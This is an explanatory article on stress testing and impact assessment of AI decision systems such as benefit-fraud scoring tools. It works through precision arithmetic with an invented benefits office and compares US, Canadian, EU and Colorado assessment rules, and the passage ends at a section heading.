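# Stress testing and impact assessment of AI systems before and after deployment

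## What stress tests and impact assessments are

Stress tests and impact assessments help an organisation judge whether to use an AI system, and on what terms. A stress test runs the system under deliberately difficult or changed conditions to find out where it fails. An impact assessment is a documented judgement of whom the system affects, how it affects them, and whether the organisation can justify using it. It is made before use begins and updated afterwards. Both methods apply to many kinds of AI, but the stakes are clearest when software influences decisions about a particular person, such as whether officials check a claimant's benefits or police stop a pedestrian. The organisation that develops such software or puts it on the market is its provider, and the organisation that uses it in its own work is its deployer.

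### From a score to a decision

A decision system is software whose output makes, or helps a person make, a decision about someone. This definition covers software that only informs a decision, which an organisation might prefer to leave out. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state benefits, is testing a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department as saying that its staff will make all the decisions. A month earlier, a member of parliament had asked the DWP how many claims its models had referred for investigation, what share of those referrals proved right, and how the rates differed between groups of claimants. UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026) records the department's reply, which gave none of those figures and said that it does not use AI to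 refer claims "directly" for fraud investigation. The two statements are compatible, but a claimant whom the model picks has to go through a review that others avoid, so the model has helped make a decision about her, whatever the official later finds.

Most decision systems of this kind produce a score. Developers take past cases with known outcomes, such as several years of benefit applications that officials checked by hand, and fit a model to the features associated with errors. The model then gives each new application a score, perhaps between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the application resembles those with errors.

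The score has no effect until someone chooses a decision threshold, the score above which the system flags a case, and decides what happens to flagged cases. If the threshold is 0.70, an application that scores 0.71 goes to an official for checking and one that scores 0.69 goes straight to payment, although the two scores hardly differ. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also flags more correct applications. Where to set it depends on how bad a missed error is compared with a needless check, which is a judgement about people and money that the model cannot provide.

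What happens after a model flags a case also varies. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, used 51 freedom of information requests to study practice at the Department for Work and Pensions and found at least five models that score claimants by risk. At least one human caseworker looks at each flagged claim. If another office used the same model to stop payments automatically, the system would be far more dangerous.

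### A benefits office with 20,000 applications

An invented benefits office receives 20,000 applications a year, of which 1,000 contain a material error, meaning one large enough to change what the office should pay. The office's tool flags 2,000 applications, and 600 of those contain a material error. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Material error | No material error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
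| Flagged | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 17,600 | 18,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Three rates describe how the tool performs, and each divides by a different total:

- The true positive rate is the share of people who should be flagged and are: 600 of 1,000, or 60%.
- Precision is the share of flagged cases that were rightly flagged: 600 of 2,000, or 30%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people who should not be flagged but are: 1,400 of 19,000, or about 7.4%.

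The last two rates are easy to confuse, and much public argument about decision systems comes from confusing them. A salesman could truthfully say that the tool wrongly flags only about 7 in every 100 people with correct applications, while a critic could truthfully say that 7 in every 10 people it flags have nothing materially wrong. Both are talking about the same 1,400 people. The figures differ because correct applications outnumber wrong ones by 19 to 1, so even a small share of the correct ones is a large number.

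The general relation, with *p* for the share of all applications that contain an error, is:

precision = (true positive rate × *p*) ÷ (true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*))

Here *p* is 5%, so the numerator is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03, the wrongly flagged part of the denominator is 0.074 × 0.95 = 0.07, and precision is 0.03 ÷ (0.03 + 0.07) = 30%. If errors became half as common and the tool's true and false positive rates stayed the same, precision would drop to about 17%. Precision therefore depends on the population as well as the tool, so a provider who measured it on one office's applications cannot promise the same figure to another office.

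At 30% precision, the tool finds six times as many errors as picking 2,000 applications at random, which would turn up about 100. It also misses 400 errors and puts 1,400 people through an unnecessary check. The office would not know about the 400 unless it also checked a random sample of the applications that the tool had passed, because officials learn the truth only about the cases they open. Without such a sample, precision is the only one of the three rates that the office can calculate.

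The invented figure is close to a real one. The DWP used an algorithm to pick housing benefit claims for review, and justified the rollout with a pilot, a limited trial on real cases, in which two out of three high-risk claims were being paid wrongly. The campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) that precision had fallen to one in three after three years of use, and put the cost of the pointless checks at about £4.4 million. The figures came from the DWP, but they cover only the claims that officials reviewed, so they don't show how many errors the algorithm missed.

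### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually test a model on held-out data. They set aside some of their past cases at random, build the model on the rest, and count how often it gets the set-aside cases right. This is a sound check that the model has learned something general rather than memorised its examples, but it is not enough to show that a system is fit for use. The benefits office illustrates one reason. Its tool is right about 600 flagged applications and 17,600 unflagged ones, which makes it 91% accurate, but a tool that never flagged anybody would be 95% accurate.

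Average accuracy also doesn't show which cases the mistakes affect or how much harm they do. *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models* (Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues, 2021) points out that the usual test weights every case and every kind of failure equally, so a system with 99% accuracy may have severe faults in the remaining 1%. The benefits office's overall accuracy would be 91% whether the errors were spread evenly or most of the 1,400 wrongly flagged applicants were people on weekly pay, whose earnings never quite match monthly records. Telling these situations apart requires measuring the results separately for each subgroup, a part of the affected population such as weekly-paid workers.

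Held-out cases come from the same source as the cases developers used to build the model, so a good result on them supports a prediction about average performance on more cases from that source. If the cases a system meets in use differ from those it was built on, which is called distribution shift, the result no longer supports a prediction about how it will perform. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a model for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they already judged cancerous. The ink would be an excellent clue in held-out photographs from the same source, but no help with a patient whom no doctor had yet examined.

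D'Amour and colleagues trained models by the same recipe on the same data, varying only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that starts off a computer's random choices. Their main finding was that the models did equally well on held-out data, but some did much better than others on stress tests. This happened in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records. A buyer could not have used held-out accuracy to decide which of the models to trust. The finding also means that a provider who retrains a model, even on identical data, should run the stress tests again, because the old results came from testing a different model.

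A stress test begins with an explicit statement of how the system ought to behave, and the testers then choose inputs that could prove the statement false. They may compare subgroups, change the data in a known way, or alter one detail of a single case. The benefits office might require that the score stay the same when an applicant writes "St" for "Street", and run the tool on a few hundred pairs of applications that differ only in that detail. *AI Assurance* (2026) uses "test" only for a check that a single input passes or fails, and "evaluation" for a score over many cases. Stress tests can take either form. They differ from the held-out test in that the testers choose the conditions deliberately. The failure rate in a stress test is therefore not a forecast, and a tool that fails on 20% of deliberately awkward applications will not necessarily fail on 20% of next year's.

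The term "stress test" comes from engineering, where engineers strain materials to see how they behave, and from banking. According to *Stress testing of banks* (Dent, Westwood and Segoviano, 2016), trading desks began testing their portfolios against hypothetical market crashes in the early 1990s, and regulators adopted the practice in earnest after the 2008 financial crisis. The scenarios banks had used before that crisis were much milder than the crisis itself. Testers of AI systems run the same risk, because they can find failures only under the conditions they think to try.

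### What an impact assessment adds

A tool could pass every stress test and still be one the office should not use, because stress tests only show how a system behaves. An impact assessment covers whether anyone needs the tool, how it affects the people it is used on, and whether something simpler would work.

Impact assessment comes from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires an assessment of a project's environmental effects before the project can go ahead, and people harmed by the project can sue the agency that accepted the assessment. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) treats this right to sue as more important than the contents of the document. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a similar process for public agencies that use automated decision systems. An agency would do its own assessment of a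 system before acquiring it, notify the public, invite comments, give outside researchers access, and let people challenge a poor assessment. It would then renew the assessment regularly, perhaps every two years.

Stating the purpose comes first and is harder than it looks. "Reducing error" could mean only recovering overpayments, or it could also include finding people the office underpays. The purpose also has to match what the model actually predicts. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes the idea of validity from the social sciences, roughly whether a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and applies it to whether an organisation should build a predictive tool at all. If officials mostly checked self-employed applicants in the past, their records contain mostly self-employed people's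 errors, and a model built on those records will partly predict whom officials used to check. The model could still be highly accurate on held-out records, because they have the same slant.

The next step is to identify the people affected. In the benefits office, they include the 1,400 applicants who face a needless check, their children, landlords waiting for rent, and the officials who must get through 2,000 cases. Reisman and colleagues argue that the "system" under assessment includes the software, the data, the history of discrimination in the setting, and the way staff interpret the output. They also distinguish harms of allocation, where a group loses access to money or opportunities, from harms of representation, where a system reinforces a group's low standing. A tool that keeps marking people of one nationality as suspect may cause the second kind of harm even when every payment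 eventually arrives.

An assessment should examine alternatives as closely as the tool, because almost any tool looks worthwhile when compared only with doing nothing. For example, if a third of the office's 1,000 errors a year come from one badly worded question about savings, rewriting the question would prevent more than 300 of them without flagging anyone. Random checks are another alternative. They find fewer errors per check than the tool does, but everyone is equally likely to be checked.

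Finally, somebody has to justify the system by stating why 600 corrected errors are worth 1,400 needless checks. Reisman and colleagues want the agency to explain why the system will bring a net benefit to the communities it affects, rather than to the agency's budget. Under this demanding standard, a tool that finds only overpayments would be hard to justify, while one that also finds underpaid claimants would be easier to justify.

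### Assessment, test and audit

German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* notes that "algorithmic audit" has no settled meaning, and that laws and policies use "audit" both for an organisation's assessment of itself and for rigorous review by outsiders with access to the data. Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) attributes part of the confusion to two separate traditions. In social science, an audit study might send out identical job applications under different names and compare the replies. In accounting, an audit checks a company's books against a set of rules. A researcher who tests a hiring tool for racial bias from outside follows the first tradition. This narrower kind of audit can clear a system of one form of discrimination but miss its other faults. A regulator who inspects the whole system for compliance with the law follows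 the second tradition.

More recent papers define these terms differently. *Audit Cards* (2025) uses "audit" for the formal process an organisation carries out and "evaluation" for the test within it. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for examining the technology. It prefers "assurance" for a continuing effort that also covers the organisation's processes, partly because "audit" suggests punishment after the fact.

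Tests, assessments and audits differ in what they produce. The benefits office tests the tool when it runs paired applications through it, which gives a result about the tool's behaviour. The office makes an assessment when it concludes, from that result and much else, that the tool may prompt a letter but must never stop a payment. An outside examiner conducts an audit by rerunning the tests and checking whether the office has kept to its conclusion. To judge a claim that a system has "passed an audit", a reader needs to know who examined it and against what standard.

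### The work in order

1. Decide whether the system needs an assessment, and how much of its surroundings the assessment must cover.
2. Choose who will carry it out, and who will provide independent review, meaning examination of the assessment by someone who took no part in building the system.
3. Design the stress tests, and write down what will count as failure before running them.
4. Read the results, including those for each subgroup and at the decision threshold that the deployer will actually use.
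5. Run a pilot.
6. Decide on full use. If risks remain, this takes a risk acceptance, a named official's signed decision to use the system despite them. Then monitor the system for as long as it runs.
7. When monitoring turns up trouble, choose between restriction (continued use under narrower conditions), suspension (a halt meant to end once stated conditions are met) and withdrawal, which is permanent.

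The office often repeats steps. It goes back to the third step when the model is retrained or a new group of applicants comes in, and to the first when the same tool is used for a new purpose.

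## Deciding which systems to assess and what to cover

An organisation can only assess the systems it knows it has, so it starts by listing them. A large public body may run dozens of models that different departments bought at different times. It is unlikely to have the staff to assess each one fully, so it needs a rule for choosing which ones to assess in depth. The United States uses a definition with a list of typical cases, Canada uses a questionnaire that produces a score, and the European Union uses a category set in law. The benefits office's tool is hard to classify under all three because it selects people for a check but leaves the final decision to an official.

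### The US definition and its presumed cases

US federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum with the number M-25-21. Most agencies must publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses, and must put any "high-impact AI" through an impact assessment and several other checks. AI is high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on any of the following:

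- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programmes
- access to critical government resources or services
- human health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, including classified information

Because officials could dispute what falls under such a broad definition, the memorandum adds fifteen categories that it presumes to be high-impact. One covers benefits, including decisions about applications and continued eligibility, detecting fraud against government services, and setting penalties. An agency can rebut the presumption, but an official has to give the agency's chief AI officer written reasons, and the agency has to publish a summary of them. Under the memorandum, a system can count as high-impact even if a human makes the final decision.

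The term "principal basis" is hard to apply. Suppose the benefits office were a federal agency. An official who opens a flagged application decides from the payslips, so the score is not the principal basis for what the applicant receives, but it is the only basis for choosing which application to open. Whether the tool is high-impact then depends on which of these two decisions the office considers, and on whether a check that could delay a payment for weeks has a "significant effect". The list supports including the tool, because it covers fraud detection even though that usually comes before an official's decision. But under a footnote, AI can be part of a decision process in a listed category without being high-impact, and an agency that wanted to avoid an assessment would rely on that footnote.

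The memorandum's definition of AI sets no minimum complexity, so it covers even a formula with three variables if the formula was fitted to data. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, however much harm that software does.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they followed the required practices, and some reclassified systems that month. An agency must stop using a high-impact system that does not comply, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The officer can grant one only if meeting a requirement would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would seriously impede critical operations. The officer must also certify each year that the waiver is still valid.

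### Canada's scored questionnaire

Canada's federal departments must complete the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire, for the automated decision systems that the government's directive covers. All of these systems are therefore assessed, and the questionnaire determines how much further work each one needs. Kaye (2024), in *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, dates the requirement to April 2019 and lists the veterans' department and the Royal Canadian Mounted Police among the bodies that have used the tool.

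The current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, the steps a department takes to reduce risk. The table shows the maximum number of points for each area of risk. The last column uses invented totals for the benefits office to show how the arithmetic works.

| Area of risk | Questions | Maximum points | Benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 12 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 8 |
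| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 9 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 5 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 27 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 33 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 94 |

The mitigation questions carry up to 77 points, of which 10 are for consultation and 67 for data quality, procedural fairness and privacy. The tool takes 15% off a department's raw impact score if the department earns at least 80% of these points, and otherwise leaves the score unchanged. The result, as a percentage of 169, determines the impact level. A system that scores 25% or less is at Level I, the mildest. Level II goes up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and anything higher is Level IV, the most serious.

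The benefits office's 94 points are 55.6% of the maximum, which is Level III. The mitigation threshold is 80% of 77 points, or 61.6, so the office stays at Level III if it earns 61 points for mitigation. With 62, its score drops to 94 × 0.85 = 79.9, or 47.3%, which is Level II. The level determines what kind of peer review the directive requires and how far humans must be involved in the decisions, so a department just below the mitigation threshold has a good reason to seek another point.

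The discount can lower a system by at most one level, and a system whose raw score is above roughly 88% of the maximum stays at Level IV however good the mitigation is.

Adding up points can also let many small concerns outweigh a serious one. A system with the worst answer to all 20 impact questions and no points anywhere else would score 52 out of 169, or 31%, and land in Level II. No real system would have that profile, since a harmful decision would also add points in other areas. Still, readers of a published result should look at the Impact total as well as the level.

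The treatment of unknown answers is harder to defend. The instructions tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but for risk questions it lowers the risk score when information is missing. Suppose the provider refuses to tell the benefits office how it collected its data, and the system's score in the Data area drops by 10 points. The raw score is now 84, or 49.7%, which puts the system in Level II without any mitigation. An office that borrows the questionnaire should give unknown risks the highest score instead.

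Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use, and they must publish the final results. Both steps make a poor answer more likely to be caught. For example, the Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* lists results from Veterans Affairs Canada for a system that supports decisions on disability benefits, so a veterans' group can read the answers and dispute them. Neither the US memorandum nor the EU's Article 27 requires an organisation to publish its assessment.

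### The EU's legal category

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that the Act treats as high-risk. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27* sets out who must carry out a "fundamental rights impact assessment" before first using such a system. Public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must do one for almost every use in the annex, but not for critical infrastructure. Any deployer that uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance must also do one. Most other private deployers are exempt, including employers that use a high-risk tool to screen job applicants.

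Annex III includes a benefits category, which the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) describe as evaluating whether a person is eligible for essential public assistance, and granting or denying it. A tool that decides who qualifies for housing support clearly belongs there. The benefits office's tool looks for errors, so the office would have to decide whether that counts as evaluating eligibility. It probably does when the error would change what the applicant is entitled to, but the wording is ambiguous.

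The Act also exempts some systems in listed categories if they pose no significant risk of harm. The provider makes this judgement first, and must document it before selling the system or putting it into service. In the US the agency using the system has to explain why it isn't high-impact, whereas in Europe the explanation may come from the company selling it. A deployer told that its new tool is exempt should ask for this document and check whether the tool profiles people. Under Article 6(3), listed systems that profile people can't be exempt, and scoring applicants from their personal data very likely counts as profiling.

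A legal category is predictable, but it gives only a yes or no answer and misses any use that lawmakers didn't think to list. A score allows finer distinctions, but departments can influence it through their answers. A definition can cover new uses, but it has to be interpreted by officials who may not want the extra work. An organisation that is free to choose could combine these approaches by presuming that any system on a list like the US one needs an assessment, using a questionnaire to decide how thorough the assessment should be, and keeping written reasons for every system it leaves out.

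### What the law requires in December 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the EU's high-risk duties. It came into force on 27 July 2026 and moved the start date of the duties for Annex III systems, including those in Article 27, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays to the technical standards and to the national authorities that would supervise the rules.

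If a system is on the market or in service before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A European benefits office that starts using a tool in November 2027 and doesn't change its design could therefore run it for more than two and a half years before having to comply. The delay does not affect the separate impact assessment under data protection law. The new regulation lets deployers refer to that assessment, or copy in the relevant parts, instead of writing the same thing twice.

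Colorado went further and removed its assessment duty. The state passed an AI law in 2024 that would have required impact assessments of high-risk systems, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which the governor signed on 14 May, replaced it before it took effect. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), the new law dropped impact assessments, risk assessment programmes and the duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027, although another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI could delay it (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026).

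The Colorado law gives individuals rights instead of requiring assessments. Deployers must tell people that they use automated technology in a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the technology played. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, "to the extent commercially reasonable". These rights would help an applicant who knows that something has gone wrong. But deployers don't have to assess beforehand whom their systems are likely to harm, and an applicant cannot tell from their own letter that, for example, most of the people who got the same letter are paid weekly.

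The Colorado law covers public benefits but excludes technology used for fraud prevention, which is on the US memorandum's list of presumed high-impact uses. An organisation that describes a tool as "fraud prevention" could therefore exempt it from the Colorado law but bring it under the memorandum. Since the label doesn't change what the tool does to applicants, an internal rule for selecting systems should be based on their effect on people.

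### Where the system ends

After choosing a system, an organisation has to decide how much of what surrounds the model to assess. The Office of Management and Budget applies its requirements to the functions that rely on AI rather than to the whole information system containing them. Article 27 instead starts with a description of the deployer's processes in which the system will be used. Reisman and colleagues define a "system" broadly, including the way staff interpret the output, which is closer to the European approach.

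An assessment that covers only the model can miss the main harm. Suppose that the benefits office sends every flagged applicant a letter asking for documents within 14 days, and that an old rule in its payment software stops the claim if nothing arrives. Of the 1,400 applicants who are flagged although nothing material is wrong, suppose 5% miss the deadline because they are in hospital, have moved, or can't get a payslip from an employer. That makes 70 people a year who lose their payments despite correct applications. The old rule stops these payments, and it is not AI under the US definition because people wrote it. An assessment of the model alone would therefore record no stopped payments, and the office might sincerely believe that its tool only prompts a letter.

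The office can set the boundary of the assessment by following one flagged application from the score to the last thing that happens to the applicant, and including every step that would have gone differently without the flag. The assessment would then cover the letter, the deadline and the official's check, but not the general rules on who qualifies for benefits, which apply whether or not the tool exists. The office should also trace the application back to the records the developers used, because those records reflect whom officials chose to check in the past.

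The assessment should describe how the official checks each case, rather than just state that "a human reviews every case". Colorado's law defines "meaningful human review" in terms that make a good checklist, even for organisations outside the state. The reviewer must have authority to override the decision, be trained for the task, consider the relevant primary evidence, avoid defaulting to the system's output, and understand the system's limitations. If the benefits officials have ten minutes per flagged case and have never seen a list of the tool's known weaknesses, the assessment should treat their review as a weak safeguard.

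### Who is affected and how badly

Organisations tend to measure the groups they already have data on. A benefits office probably records age and sex, but may not record whether someone is paid weekly or needs help reading letters. Yet either of these may make a needless check likely or harmful. It's better to list the groups first, by asking who would find each step difficult, and then see which ones the data can identify. The Canadian questionnaire covers people with disabilities and groups that have been denied equal treatment, and includes questions on how the system performs for people with different combinations of characteristics. Where the data can't identify a group, the assessment should name the group and mark its results as unknown.

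The tool can also affect people it never flags. It misses 400 applications with errors, and some may be from people the office underpays, who would have benefited from a check. If each check takes three hours, 2,000 checks take 6,000 hours, roughly a year's work for three or four full-time staff. Unless the office hires more people, everyone else waits longer for a decision.

Neither the US memorandum nor Article 27 prescribes a scale for weighing harms. Many organisations multiply likelihood by severity to get one number per risk, which is quick but can conceal the judgement that matters most. The benefits office might compare two of its harms like this:

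| | Needless check | Correct claim stopped after a missed deadline |
|---|---|---|
| People a year | 1,400 | 70 |
| What happens | Paperwork, worry, a delay of some weeks | No income, missed rent, debt |
| Can the office undo it? | Mostly | It can pay the money back, but not reverse an eviction |

If the office counts a stopped claim as 20 times as bad as a needless check, the two harms are equal, at 1,400 each. At 50 times as bad, stopped claims are a much larger problem. The office can't tell from the data whether 20 or 50 is right. The assessment should report the number of people affected and the severity separately, so that whoever signs it can see both. It should also treat permanence separately, as the Canadian tool does with its questions about how long an effect lasts and whether it can be reversed. The assessment should give the source of each estimate. Before the tool goes into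 use, the 5% figure for missed deadlines is a guess, perhaps based on how people respond to the office's other letters, and a pilot can replace it with a count.

### What the system is compared with

A tool's benefit depends on what the office would otherwise do. The US memorandum requires agencies to state the expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes" and to consider the effects of both using and not using AI. Article 27 does not require a comparison.

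The benefits office's tool flags 2,000 files a year and finds errors in 600 of them, about 500 more than random checks would find. But few offices choose files at random. If officials already find errors in 400 of the 2,000 files they pick by experience each year, the tool's gain is 200 more errors found and 200 fewer needless checks. That may still be worthwhile, but it's a much weaker case for an expensive contract.

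The comparison should cover both how many needless checks there are and who undergoes them. If the existing process's 1,600 needless checks fall fairly evenly across all applicants, and the tool's 1,400 fall mostly on people paid weekly, the total has gone down but weekly-paid applicants are worse off. The office can find this out only if it collects figures on the existing process before the tool replaces it.

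### When to assess again

An assessment describes a system at one time, in one setting. M-25-21 requires agencies to schedule reassessments, and to reassess after a "significant modification", a change that makes earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading. The change can be to the software or to the conditions in which staff use it. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also requires scheduled reviews, and recommends more frequent ones if the system handles many cases, affects many people, operates in a fast-changing environment or is at Level III or IV. Article 27 sets no schedule. Deployers update the information when they consider that something has changed, so those that aren't looking for changes may never update it.

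Some of the most important changes to a system don't alter the model. If the benefits office lowers its decision threshold from 0.70 to 0.60, the number of flagged applications might rise from 2,000 to 3,500. An assessment should therefore list in advance the changes that would trigger a new assessment. For this office, they could include a new version of the model, a different threshold, a new group of applicants, a new use for the score, and any change to the letter or its deadline.

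Deployers need to know about changes to a system before they can act on them. From January 2027, Colorado will require developers to notify deployers of updates likely to affect a system's output or performance in its intended use, including changes to default settings. Deployers elsewhere can require the same notice in their contracts with developers.

Article 27 also lets a deployer rely on an earlier assessment, or on one by the provider, "in similar cases". This could save small offices a lot of work, but two offices that use the same software are not necessarily similar cases. The tool's precision will be lower in an office where errors are rarer.

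### What the required contents leave out

The US memorandum lists seven things that an assessment must contain, and Article 27 lists six. They overlap less than one might expect.

| Subject | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Intended purpose and expected benefit, compared with existing processes | Description of the processes in which the deployer will use the system |
| Data | Quality of the data and its fitness for the purpose | None |
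| Extent of use | None | Period and frequency of use |
| People affected | None | Categories of people and groups likely to be affected |
| Harms | Potential impacts on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties | Specific risks of harm to those people and groups |
| Response to harm | Planned mitigation | Measures to take if the risks materialise, including governance and complaints |
| Human oversight | None | How the deployer will carry it out |
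| Costs | Direct costs and expected savings | None |
| Reassessment | Schedule and procedures | None |
| Independent review | Findings of a reviewer inside the agency | None |
| Risk acceptance | Signature of the official who accepts the risk | None |

Some of these gaps are smaller than they look, because the US memorandum covers human oversight and appeals in separate requirements, and in Europe the provider is mainly responsible for data quality. Other gaps affect what an organisation can conclude. A European deployer could describe in detail whom its system may harm without stating the system's benefits, so a reader could not tell whether the harm was justified. Nobody has to sign the document either, although the deployer must send the results to the national market surveillance authority.

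The US requirements are weakest on identifying the people affected. An agency has to describe what its data contain about groups that anti-discrimination law protects, but it does not have to list the groups the system is likely to affect. Weekly-paid workers are not a protected group, so an agency could complete all seven parts without mentioning them. Neither list requires an organisation to consider alternatives it isn't already using, such as rewriting the benefits office's badly worded question about savings. An organisation that wants a sound assessment should cover all eleven rows of the table and add such alternatives.

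### Measured impacts and the harms people suffer

An organisation could fill in every row and still miss what matters to the people affected. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues raise this objection in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (2021), arguing that assessors construct "impacts" in order to evaluate a project, and that these can differ greatly from the harm people actually experience. Organisations will tend to choose impacts that they can easily measure and understand, and may then improve the measured results while the harm continues.

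In the benefits office, the time a needless check takes is an incomplete measure of the harm it does, though it is the obvious one. Suppose the office cuts the average from 21 days to 15. An applicant who borrowed money for rent in the first week is no better off. The average also doesn't reflect the harm to someone who found the letter so frightening that she withdrew her claim. Her case may even lower the average, since a withdrawn claim closes quickly.

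Organisations still have reason to measure impacts despite this objection. Without numbers, the benefits office couldn't compare its tool with the officials' own choices or notice that one group is doing worse. Metcalf and colleagues propose constructing impacts that are as close as possible to the actual harms, drawing on several kinds of expertise and on the communities affected. This works only if those people are involved while the scope can still change. If the office talked to a dozen applicants who had been through a check, and to the advisers who help them, it would probably soon hear about the 14-day letter. It could then count how many people with correct applications lose their payments after a flag, which is much closer to the harm than the length of a check.

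Current rules give little weight to consulting the people affected. In Canada, consultation is worth 10 of the 77 mitigation points, and a department needs 62 to take 15% off its risk score, so it could get the reduction without earning any points for consultation. The US memorandum requires agencies to offer the public a way to give feedback "where appropriate". The AI Act only suggests, in recital 96 of its preamble, that deployers could involve representatives of the groups affected. Starting from a list of rights is a partial substitute, because the list does not depend on what the organisation measures. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, produced by the civil-society group ECNL with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, takes this approach and is written mainly for public authorities.

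The people who turn up to a consultation may not be typical, and those who gave up their claims are the hardest to find. A dozen interviews can show that a harm exists but not how common it is. The organisation also decides the final scope, so it can hear people's concerns and change nothing. A simple safeguard is to record each harm that people raised, whether the assessment covers it and, if not, why.

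## Choosing who performs the assessment

The people who know a decision system best usually want it to go ahead. Its developers have spent months on it, and the manager who bought it has promised savings. Someone with no stake in the result can more easily call the system a bad idea, but may lack access to the data that would prove it. The table shows the usual position of seven kinds of assessor, though a contract or a law can change most of the entries.

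| Assessor | Access | Who pays | Can it publish? | Must anyone act on its findings? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development team | Code, data and test results, but little about what happens to people afterwards | Provider | Only if the provider agrees | No |
| Deployer's own staff | Case files and complaints, but often not the model | Deployer | Only if the deployer agrees | No |
| Internal reviewer outside the project | Potentially everything the deployer holds | Deployer | Rarely | Only if the reviewer can block the launch |
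| Commissioned academics or laboratory | Whatever the contract grants | Usually the provider or deployer | If the contract allows it | No |
| Private auditor | Whatever the contract grants | Usually the provider or deployer | Usually the client decides | Only if a law or contract requires it |
| Regulator or inspector | Records it can demand by law | The public | Usually, with sensitive parts removed | A regulator can often give orders, while an inspector usually only recommends |
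| Journalists or campaign groups | Public records and the accounts of people affected | Readers, donors or foundations | Yes | No, unless a court steps in |

### Assessors inside the organisation

The provider's developers should run the first stress tests, since they can fix a fault as soon as they find it. They also know undocumented details, such as which columns of the data they had to patch. But they tend to test for problems they thought of while building the tool. In the benefits office, the letter's 14-day deadline stops some correct claims, but the developers would have no reason to know this. The office's staff can count those claims from the case files. However, they may know little about the model if the provider treats its code and data as trade secrets. Some of them will also have to defend the purchase.

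A reviewer from another part of the organisation avoids some of these problems and doesn't have to negotiate a contract before seeing the files. The US memorandum on federal AI requires a review of this kind for high-impact systems, and internal policy at the IRS, the US tax authority, makes senior data officials responsible for arranging one for every high-impact use. The review's independence depends mostly on who the reviewer reports to. If the head of fraud detection decides the reviewer's next promotion, writing a critical report on the fraud tool takes some courage, even for a reviewer who had no part in building it.

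### Assessors from outside

Universities and specialist laboratories have skills that few deployers have, and academics usually want to publish. But the client chooses the question, as Essex Police did when it commissioned two studies of its facial recognition system. If the benefits office asks a university only whether its tool treats men and women alike, the university could correctly answer that it does. The office could then present the tool as independently tested, even though nobody had checked how it treats weekly-paid applicants.

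Private auditors are easy to find in some countries. Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026), in *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, cite a British government study that counted 524 firms selling AI assurance, 84 of them specialists. They also cite a survey in which only 37% of self-described algorithmic auditing practitioners had ever taken part in an audit. Training and accreditation are at an early stage, so a buyer should ask to see an auditor's earlier reports. An auditor who hopes to be hired again also has a reason to be lenient.

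Regulators and inspectors can legally demand records, so they don't depend on the organisation's goodwill. But they examine few systems, and often arrive after a system has been running for years.

Journalists and campaign groups choose their own questions and can publish what they find, but they may not get access to the system. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe how Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that matches government records about the same person. The authorities refused access, so Amnesty published its method and its human rights findings instead. A court can order access and compel those responsible to act. In Buenos Aires, two civil-society groups went to court over the city's facial recognition system, which could lawfully search only for people on a list of fugitives. Technical examinations ordered by the court showed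 that users had searched for more than 15,000 people who were not on the list, and the challenge ended with a ruling that the system was unconstitutional.

### Independence and access

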